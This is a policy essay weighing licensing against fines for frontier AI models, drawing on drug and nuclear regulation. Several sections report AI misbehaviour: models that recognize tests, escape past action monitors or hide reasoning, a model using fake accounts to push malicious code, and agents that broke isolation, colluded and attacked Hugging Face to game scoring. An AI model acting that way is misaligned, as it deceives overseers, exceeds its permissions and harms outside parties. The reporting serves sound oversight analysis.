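Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 by September 1, with ten business days of access to the model. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

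Both assessments mainly concerned the model's ability to do AI research. Other tests face similar limits. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that rapid development and the rising cost of computing power were putting pressure on the researchers who test frontier models.

METR's October review came closer to what a licensing authority would need. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. They worked only from the internal version of the risk report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far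 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The legal effect of such a review would depend on who had the burden of proof. If a license required the developer to prove that its model was not misaligned, this review would be a reason to refuse the license. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, the Secretary would have to show an imminent catastrophic risk. A review that found the risk was probably low would not help the Secretary do that, so the model could stay on the market.

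Reviewers can get better access. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it worked with extensive non-public data. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A licensing authority could see such evidence and keep it confidential, though outsiders would then have to trust its judgment.

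Even with better access, a reviewer may disagree with the developer about what the evidence means. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A license based on that threshold would need a rule for close cases. A license that required T would raise a narrower question, which a reviewer might be able to settle from the training records.

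### Models that recognize a test

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognize an emissions test, but an AI model can learn to recognize a test without anyone intending it. Carpenter and Ezell note that training might encourage a model to behave well in tests and differently in use, because developers reward the behavior they see.

Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves in a fraction *f* of the situations it meets, but recognizes a test with probability *r* and then behaves well. Its chance of passing *n* independent tests is

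(1 − *f* × (1 − *r*))ⁿ.

Suppose *f* is 1 percent, the reviewer runs 1,000 tests, and a safe model always passes. Before testing, the reviewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model is unsafe.

| Chance of recognizing each test | Chance that an unsafe model passes all 1,000 | Chance that a model that passes is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 1 in 23,000 | About 1 in 200,000 |
| 90% | 37% | 3.9% |
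| 99% | 90% | 9.1% |

In the bottom row, 1,000 perfect results barely change the reviewer's opinion. Another 1,000 would lower the last figure only to 8.3 percent. More realistic tests would help more because they would reduce *r*, but the reviewer has to know *r* to judge how strong the evidence is.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard that can be. AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code.

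XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better in later tests because of improved training or because they recognized that they were being evaluated. The newer models are safer if the improvement came from training, but may not be if it came from recognizing the test. An authority that saw only the rate of misbehavior would approve them in either case.

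A reviewer can check a model's written reasoning, the text many models produce while working on a problem, for signs that the model recognizes it is being tested, but this evidence is becoming less reliable. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how the ability to oversee AI might change. By December, AISI had tracked several of the properties relevant to oversight in its tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

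One of AISI's measures was how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any steps. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong student about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved ones that would take about 40, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the results. A model that can do that much unwritten reasoning could also recognize a test without mentioning it. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when AISI told them to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without instructions.

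AISI also told models to escape from simulated test environments while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out. The figure for earlier models was below 15 percent. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

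Testing is still useful despite these results, because failing a test is good evidence against a model even if passing means little. But in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI states that "Alignment is not solved" and does not think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning. An approval based on behavior would become less reliable as models became more capable.

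### Whether the developer applied T and whether T worked

A reviewer can check that a developer applied T without judging how the finished model behaves. The reviewer would examine the training code, the logs, records of computing power and copies of the model saved at different stages of training. The reviewer could also repeat a short part of the training from one saved copy and compare the result with the next. A model that recognizes tests cannot change these records if the developer stores them where the model has no access.

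Checking that T worked is much harder. T might have failed by chance even though the developer applied it correctly, or a later round of training might have weakened its effect. If researchers had a reliable measure of T's effect inside a model, the reviewer could use it. Otherwise the evidence would come largely from the model's behavior, which may change when the model recognizes that it is being tested.

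Still, the easier check, which only establishes that developers have applied T, could secure most of the benefit. T cuts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. If it did this in nine models out of ten and had no effect in the tenth, the easier check would bring the average risk down to 1.9 in 1,000. That would prevent $8.1 billion of expected damage per model, compared with $9 billion if T always worked, and would still far exceed the $2 billion that T costs.

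T's presence could become a substitute for safety, much as a surrogate end point stood in for proof of benefit with the drug Makena. A developer that needed only to show it had applied T might also change the rest of its training in ways that made T less effective. An authority could require further studies after release, but Carpenter and Ezell report that by 2013 companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised for drugs approved in 2008.

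Somebody also has to inspect the records. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators "employee-like access", including to assess how it trains its models. A check on T would need this kind of access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR, which Amodei gave as an example of such an evaluator, has close social ties to the industry and too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. A statute could give public inspectors a right of access that the developer could not withdraw, but supplying the staff would be harder. Carpenter and Ezell point out that US government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners.

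Either regime could use these inspectors. Under a penalty rule, requiring developers to keep complete training records would help, because the authority could then punish a developer for missing records without first proving that T was missing.

### The Hugging Face break-in

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began a test of its models' hacking skills that launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

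OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and these agents looked for other ways to get a passing score. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scoring worked. The agents recognized that it was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their account.

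A release license would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove it was an internal research prototype "not intended for release", so OpenAI would never have applied for a license. A stricter review of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, might have made the attack smaller, but the prototype would still have been running.

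A license for internal use might not have prevented it either. The agents were taking a test, and an authority has to let a developer test a model before deciding whether staff may use it. A more useful rule would have set conditions for the test itself, such as a properly sealed environment, as soon as the developer had a model to run. An authority could attach those conditions to a training license or make them a duty backed by fines.

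Government testers need the same rule. AISI deliberately left internet access on when it tested Mythos 5, as was its standard practice at the time. A licensing system that required more tests of dangerous abilities would create more occasions for this kind of accident unless it also regulated how people ran the tests.

### Licenses for training, internal use and release

Developers can make substantial use of a model internally before releasing it. In August 2026, Anthropic had two unreleased successors to Mythos 5, and its staff were using the more capable one heavily, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic reviews models before internal use, but no license requires it to. Outsiders can examine internal use if developers allow it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of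 the agents they used internally for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

| License for | What the reviewer could examine | What it would catch | What it would miss | How a violation would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Plans, security and past conduct | A plan without T, or without safe test conditions | A developer that abandons its plan | Large use of computing power; employees |
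| Internal use | Training records and test results | A finished model without T, before staff rely on it | Harm during the tests | Inspections; usage logs; employees |
| Release | The same, plus the record of internal use | A model without T, before the public gets it | Earlier harm; models never released | Almost anyone could notice |

A training license would work best if inspectors followed the training and checked the records as the developer produced them. The developer would learn about a problem with T while there was still time to fix it, and the release decision could rely on work the inspectors had already done.

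An unlicensed training run would be fairly easy to notice if the developer rented its computing power, because the supplier could report the run. A developer with its own data centers has no such supplier, though it still buys chips and electricity.

Unlicensed internal use is the hardest violation to detect. Anthropic's search of its own records for harm suggests how much work detection would take. In July, the company reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), its scan had covered about 141,000 transcripts but had missed some with internet access. A fourth case, from January, came to light only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. The review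 found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

An inspector could not have conducted that search from outside, and the developer took months to find an incident involving real victims. A missing technique might leave no victims. *Suspicious Minds* (Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter, 2026) describes another delayed discovery. OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May, and independent researchers uncovered the attack only later.

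A license for internal use would need inspections and protection for employees who report violations, just as a penalty rule would. The license's advantage would be that a developer could no longer treat silence as permission. The law could define internal use as giving a model access to the company's real systems or work. Sealed tests would then not need a license but would still be subject to safety conditions.

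### Published weights and foreign developers

Once a developer has published a model's weights, a recall can't retrieve every copy, and a fine doesn't change the copies. The case for approval before release is therefore much stronger for published weights than for a model the developer can withdraw.

The reviewer would also have to establish whether T can withstand fine-tuning, which is harder. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, and might remove T deliberately or by accident. The authority could test this by spending a fixed sum on attempts to undo T. If a few thousand dollars was enough, the training records would prove that the developer had applied T, but would be little evidence that copies in use a month later still had it. Carpenter and Ezell mention research into models that resist such changes, but leave open how far it can solve the problem.

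The threat of a penalty can still deter a developer with something to lose from publishing the weights. It works less well against the people who modify them, who may be numerous, anonymous and unable to pay. Licensing each modified version would also be difficult, since the authority would first have to find these people.

Either regime is hard to enforce against developers outside the United States. The government can forbid a foreign company to sell an unlicensed model to Americans, or fine it for selling one without T. But it can collect the fine only if the company has assets the government can seize or a foreign court helps. The government can enforce a license refusal without collecting money, by ordering US cloud companies not to host the model and US businesses not to buy it.

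That threat is serious for a company with many American customers. Suppose a foreign developer earns a quarter of its $22 million a day in the United States. By leaving out T, it gains three months of sales everywhere else, worth about $1.5 billion, but then loses about $5.5 million a day in American sales, so it would be worse off after about a year. A developer with no American customers would lose nothing, nor would one that publishes its weights for free and doesn't depend on American revenue.

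Neither regime could make such a developer use T if it trained and used a model abroad, and the damage might still reach the United States over the internet. A strict American rule could also encourage developers to move abroad. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common minimum standards between countries would matter far more for AI than for drugs. They note that a race to the bottom is not inevitable, since European drug regulation was once more lenient than the FDA's and moved toward it. But that change took decades, and a developer could publish a model without T in a few hours.

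## Delay, error, political control and constitutional challenge

A regulator that licenses products can approve a dangerous one, or refuse or delay a safe one. In medicine, some patients die from a bad drug that the agency approved, and others die waiting for a good one.

Drug trials are usually designed to give an ineffective drug at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated the limit that would minimize the total expected harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. It was 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, so the usual limit was far too strict for that disease. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the usual limit was too lenient, since the calculated one was 1.2 percent.

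The same reasoning applies to T. Suppose a reviewer doubts that a developer used T, and a refusal would delay the model by three months whether or not the doubt is justified. The delay costs the developer $2 billion, while releasing a model without T adds $9 billion of expected damage. Refusing does more good than harm if the chance that T is missing is above 2/9, or about 22 percent. If the delay also costs the model's users $4 billion, this threshold rises to 67 percent. The lower the threshold, the stronger the case for putting the burden of proof on the developer rather than the authority.

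An agency may not weigh the two mistakes this evenly. When a drug harms people, the public can see the victims and ask who approved it. Someone who dies because a drug came a year late seldom knows it would have helped. Officials therefore have a reason to be too cautious. The bias might be weaker for AI, because the developer of a delayed model knows what it is losing and can complain to Congress.

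### The cost of slow and hasty drug reviews

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) tried to measure what the 1962 drug law cost patients. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate how much of the decline the law caused, Peltzman fitted a model to data from 1948 to 1962. It related the number of new drugs to prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. For the years after 1962 the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year, so Peltzman attributed the whole decline to the law. He then compared the value of the missing drugs with the money patients saved by not buying ineffective ones, and found a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on all drug purchases.

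Peltzman's model uses only fifteen annual observations to forecast the next eight years. Useful drugs might have become harder to find in the 1960s, and thalidomide might have made companies more careful even without a new law. A worldwide shortage of ideas should have affected Britain as well as the United States. In 1960 and 1961 the United States got 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain, but from 1966 to 1971 it got only 0.52 times as many. That is a relative fall of 54 percent, compared with the 66 percent that Peltzman's model implies for the same years, so much of the decline seems to have been specific to the United States.

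The paper does not fully evaluate drug approval because it leaves out the law's effects on drug safety, which Peltzman covered in a longer study. Policymakers gave studies of this kind an "exceedingly chilly reception," according to an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency promised to meet review deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimate that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their upper limit on the harm is about 56,000 years of life, which assumes that faster review was to blame for every drug later withdrawn as unsafe and that nobody had benefited from those drugs.

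Deadlines may still have led to some bad decisions. Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA who later wrote about an AI version of it, studied drugs approved from 1993 to 2005. The FDA pointed out errors in his first figures. After he corrected them, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved just before a deadline had later run into severe safety problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, reanalyzed a follow-up study from 2012 with cleaner data and more control variables, and found that the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. (Nardinelli was an FDA economist.)

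NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020) summarizes a study by Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li of a much larger sample, 3,312 US drug approvals from 1980 to 2016. About 15 percent came in December, nearly twice what an even spread across months would give, and approvals also surged, though less, at the end of each month and before holidays. Drugs approved in these surges led to more hospitalizations and deaths than other drugs, even after adjusting for the disease they treat. The researchers estimate that rushed reviews cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. They suggest that reviewers lean toward approval because their managers can count approvals immediately, while side effects appear later.

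This is consistent with the idea that agencies are too cautious, because an agency can demand years of evidence and then review it too quickly in the week before Christmas.

### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. A year later the agency received the results of a trial in which 0.5 percent of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of those on an older drug, naproxen. At first people attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* The label did not warn of heart attacks until April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial against a placebo found that Vioxx did increase the risk of heart attacks.

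More than 80 million people had taken Vioxx by then, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*. Nobody knows how many it killed. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* puts the toll in the United States at about 100,000 heart attacks and 10,000 deaths. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites an estimate of up to 120,000 heart attacks and similar events, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal.

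The FDA had relied on evidence from the company it was regulating. Reports of the main trials left out some of the heart attacks and deaths. In the placebo trial, the extra risk appeared only after 18 months, too late for a short pre-approval trial to detect. When warning signs appeared, researchers urged the FDA to demand more safety trials, but it asked only for precautions on the label, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. Approval in May 1999 had also reversed the burden of proof. The 2000 trial would have been a reason to withhold the drug if its results had come before approval, but they only started a dispute because the drug was already approved.

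An AI authority could make the same mistake with T. If a model passed review and researchers later found signs that T had failed, the authority might spend years debating those signs while people kept using the model.

### How far licensing explains the cost of reactors

Opponents of licensing also point to nuclear power, which became much more expensive in the United States after the 1960s. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) examined five decades of US data. More than half of the rise in costs from 1976 to 1987 came from "soft" factors outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled from 1976 to 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. Regulation may have caused some of the soft costs too, since inspections and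 design changes require more supervision.

Costs also varied between countries that all license their reactors. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compared 349 reactors in seven countries and found rapid escalation in the United States, much milder increases in many other places, and declines in some countries and periods. Licensing alone therefore can't explain the American increase, although the way the United States licensed its reactors might. At Vogtle in Georgia, the second of the two new reactors entered service twelve years after the owners got their license.

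Changing requirements halfway through construction is especially expensive. An AI developer would face the same problem if an authority added T after a training run had begun, so a training license should settle early which techniques the developer must use.

### Entrenchment, capture and retaliation

Critics of AI licensing expect a review to be even more harmful in an industry that releases new models every few months. Castro makes this case in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank. He notes that the safety review of a new aircraft takes five to nine years. Nobody proposes a review that long for a model, but even the 90-day review in Romney's bill could cost a developer about $2 billion, as much as T. The authority could avoid most of this delay by inspecting models during training.

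Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, in an essay quoted by the AI Now Institute, call licensing "a dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". One worry is that licensing would protect large companies from new competitors. If an application costs $50 million to prepare, that is 0.1 percent of a year's revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, but 10 percent for one with $500 million. Smith, who favors licensing, concedes that overbroad rules could "lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies".

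Drug approval offers some evidence for the concern. *Peltzman Revisited* found that after the United States eased the approval of generic drugs in 2017, many more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. The added competition discouraged some innovation, but consumers gained more from it than they lost from the reduced innovation.

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations exempts most small companies, and those above it already spend far more on computing power than an application would cost. If a new company can't withstand a three-month delay, a rule requiring T will hurt it whether the government enforces the rule with a license or a fine. Licensing adds only the expense of applying and the wait for a decision.

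Another worry is capture, where the industry gains control of the agency that regulates it. The AI Now Institute, which is more sympathetic to an FDA for AI, warns of capture and of "check-box certification" that could distract from existing enforcement. The Atomic Energy Commission's leniency over emergency cooling is a good reason to take this seriously. But an agency that brings cases can be captured too, and its capture is harder to see because it just brings fewer cases, while a licensing authority that lets a model through without T at least has to issue a formal approval.

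Political retaliation may be the hardest objection to answer. An official who can hold up a model could use that power to make a developer use T, but could also use it to demand a political favor or changes in what the model tells people about the government. Castro asks how Anthropic's recent dispute with the Department of War would have gone if the government could have blocked everything the company wanted to sell. The Cato Institute considers the risk of retaliation "particularly high" for AI because people use it to create expressive content.

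However, the government can put pressure on developers without a licensing law, as it did when it used export controls to suspend Fable 5. Cato's analysts describe the White House's approach in 2026 as "a licensing system in disguise". They still oppose FDA-style approval, but they point out that a vetting system created by Congress would at least have to give public reasons, let companies appeal and stay within its statutory powers. They consider the informal system, which lacks those safeguards, "somehow worse than a formal licensing process".

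A good license can also help the companies that receive one, a possibility Peltzman considers in a footnote. If buyers can't tell good drugs from bad ones, they will pay more for drugs that someone has independently tested. A private tester struggles to sell this information, because people who haven't paid can learn it from those who have. If drug companies pay instead, buyers may not believe the results. A government agency can solve both problems, and if the added trust were worth more than the cost of approval, companies would introduce more drugs. Peltzman's figures suggest that this did not happen after 1962. It might happen with T if customers such as hospitals and banks wanted a model with T but could not inspect the training records themselves.

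### Rules that outlast the best technique

The more exactly a rule describes a method, the harder it may be to replace that method with a better one. From 1974 to 1988, nuclear reactor owners had to calculate the performance of their emergency cooling systems using the methods in an appendix to federal regulations, even as researchers developed more realistic ones.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, explain why an agency may be slow to update its rules when the science changes. The White House may take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule. The public then gets 30 to 60 days to comment, or as many as 180 if the rule is complex, and the final version goes back to the White House for up to another 90 days. These steps can take up to eight months for an ordinary rule and about a year for a complex one, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. Mark and Scher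 think safety techniques could advance faster than this. Congress can exempt an agency from some of the steps, and the agency may skip public comment for good cause, such as an emergency.

A simpler precaution is to let developers use T or any method they can show to be at least as effective. Either a license or a rule backed by fines could include this option. Under licensing, a developer with a new method would have to convince the authority before releasing the model. With fines, it could release the model at once but might have to defend the method later. Fines work better if developers are usually right about their new methods, and worse if they tend to be overconfident.

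Licensing may have an advantage when T is new. An authority can require T as a condition of each license, without first finishing a general rule, if its statute allows.

### Selective enforcement, settlements and uncertainty

The same objections apply to penalties. An agency that cannot sue every violator has to choose among them, and it may not choose the worst. Roberta Karmel prosecuted cases for the Securities and Exchange Commission, later became one of its commissioners, and wrote a memoir critical of the agency. In passages quoted by the Cato Institute, she recalled preferring cases in which she "might push the law to a new frontier" and admitted that routine ones "tend to be ignored". An agency might likewise treat a developer that quietly left out T as a routine case and ignore it.

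An administration can also choose not to enforce the rules against its friends. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. If the agency declined to punish a well-connected developer for leaving out T, rivals that had paid $2 billion to use it would probably have no remedy against the agency. A developer denied a license, however, can challenge the denial in court.

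Penalty cases often end without a judge deciding what the law required. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits over Vioxx without admitting fault. Suppose a developer that left out T has an even chance of losing a case worth $4 billion. It should be willing to pay about $2 billion to settle, and the agency may prefer a certain $2 billion to a long trial. But unless the settlement says that leaving out T was illegal, the next developer learns only how much leaving it out might cost.

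That uncertainty can lead to too much caution as well as too little. When a statute requires only "reasonable" precautions, a nervous company may delay a safe model for fear of a lawsuit, while a confident one may release a dangerous model, expecting to win in court. Under licensing, a developer learns before release whether the agency accepts its precautions. A penalty rule can provide nearly as much certainty if it specifies T and lets a developer ask the agency in advance whether its method complies.

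### Whether a license restrains speech

Castro thinks AI models have more in common with publishing and speech than with drugs. The comparison matters legally because American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are government orders that block communication in advance. Courts ordinarily let the government stop the publication of information only if publishing it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". That test comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, which the government lost.

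It is unclear whether an AI model counts as speech. In a 1999 encryption case, a federal appeals court gave constitutional protection to source code, which programmers read, but not to object code, which only machines read. The decision never became binding precedent, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a model's weights like object code, since nobody uses trillions of numbers to express an idea to another person. They think the First Amendment probably does protect training algorithms and the text people produce with a model.

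If a court decided that a model license did restrict speech, it would probably treat the license as an administrative prior restraint, as it would a permit for a parade. The government can require such permits, but the law must contain four safeguards:

- clear standards for granting or refusing permission
- a prompt decision
- access to a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

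The last safeguard would take away much of what makes a license useful. The FDA can refuse a drug for lack of information, but an AI authority might be unable to refuse a model on that ground. It might have to prove that T was missing when only the developer had the records. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring applicants to submit complete training records, so that the authority could reject an application without them.

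Courts don't require these safeguards for a permit scheme that regulates only the time, place or manner of speech, regardless of its content. A rule requiring T is more likely to qualify for this exception than a test of whether a model gives instructions for making a bioweapon, because T concerns how the developer trains the model. But T also changes what the model writes, so a developer could argue that requiring it is censorship.

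The classification affects how strong the government's justification must be. A rule that targets particular content must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, while a neutral rule needs only a substantial connection to an important one. Courts have accepted highway safety as important, so preventing a catastrophe should easily qualify. They have also upheld restrictions on software, including designs for printing guns and a program that simulated a nuclear reactor, because of what the software does. Mark and Scher warn that some judges may find preventing the loss of control over an AI too abstract to be a compelling interest, and would more readily accept preventing the danger of bioweapons. T is meant to prevent loss of control, so this would be a serious problem if a court decided that the rule targeted content.

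A fine for releasing a model without T avoids the rules on prior restraint, because the developer can release the model first and contest the fine afterwards. If the fine punished the developer for the content of the model's output, a court could still apply the stricter test. Laws that make developers publish safety plans can also raise a free-speech objection, since the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated categories such as hate speech.

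Stop orders are closer to prior restraints than fines are, but the FRONTIER Act's hearing and court review would already supply most of the safeguards.

### Courts and the regulator's powers

An AI regulator would also need a clearer statute than older agencies did. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides a question of major economic or political significance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that whether to license AI is such a question, and they conclude that no existing agency could require licenses under present law. A president might try to use the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to secure supplies for national defense, but they consider the legal risk too high.

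*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) removed another advantage. For forty years, when a statute was ambiguous, courts had accepted any reasonable interpretation by the agency that administered it. Now they decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may still find the agency's reasoning persuasive.

Romney's bill, for example, would have let an office set standards for red-teaming "and other appropriate techniques". If the office had required T and a developer had objected, a judge would have decided whether Congress meant to include techniques like T. The FTC would have the same difficulty if it argued that leaving out T was an unfair practice. Congress can prevent the dispute by naming T or by explicitly letting the agency decide which techniques are appropriate, because courts still respect such grants of discretion. The decision also leaves agencies more discretion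 over factual questions, such as whether T works.

The agency would still have to explain its reasons. In 1983, the Supreme Court rejected the government's decision to drop a requirement that cars have airbags or automatic seat belts, because regulators had not justified the change. The same principle would make a rule about T slower to write, but would also keep a new administration from abandoning it without a good explanation.

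### The President's control over the regulator

Until recently, Congress could have tried to protect an AI regulator from political pressure by making it an independent commission, whose members the President could remove only for causes such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that this limit on removal was unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission.

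The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) predicts that the decision will affect dozens of similar agencies. The Court treated issuing regulations, deciding cases and suing in federal court as uses of the executive power that belongs to the President. On the same day, it upheld the removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of that institution's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack.

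The President could therefore probably fire an AI commissioner for refusing a license to a favored company or granting one to a company the President disliked. The ruling makes the fear of retaliation more reasonable, but it isn't a reason to prefer federal penalties to licensing, because the President has the same control over the officials who decide whom to sue.

The President cannot remove California's attorney general, who is elected by the state's voters, so a developer that left out T might still face a state lawsuit after the federal government decided not to act. A federal law that overrides the state laws would remove much of that protection.

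Congress can still make it harder for one person to control an agency's decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission can act. If the commission had members from both parties, a minority-party member might then have to consent. The Court has also never questioned general procedural laws, such as those requiring public notice and comment.

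These protections can leave an agency unable to act, for example if the Senate declines to confirm enough members. A law requiring approval would then keep every new model off the market, including those with T, while a law based on fines or stop orders would let every model stay on sale, including those without T.
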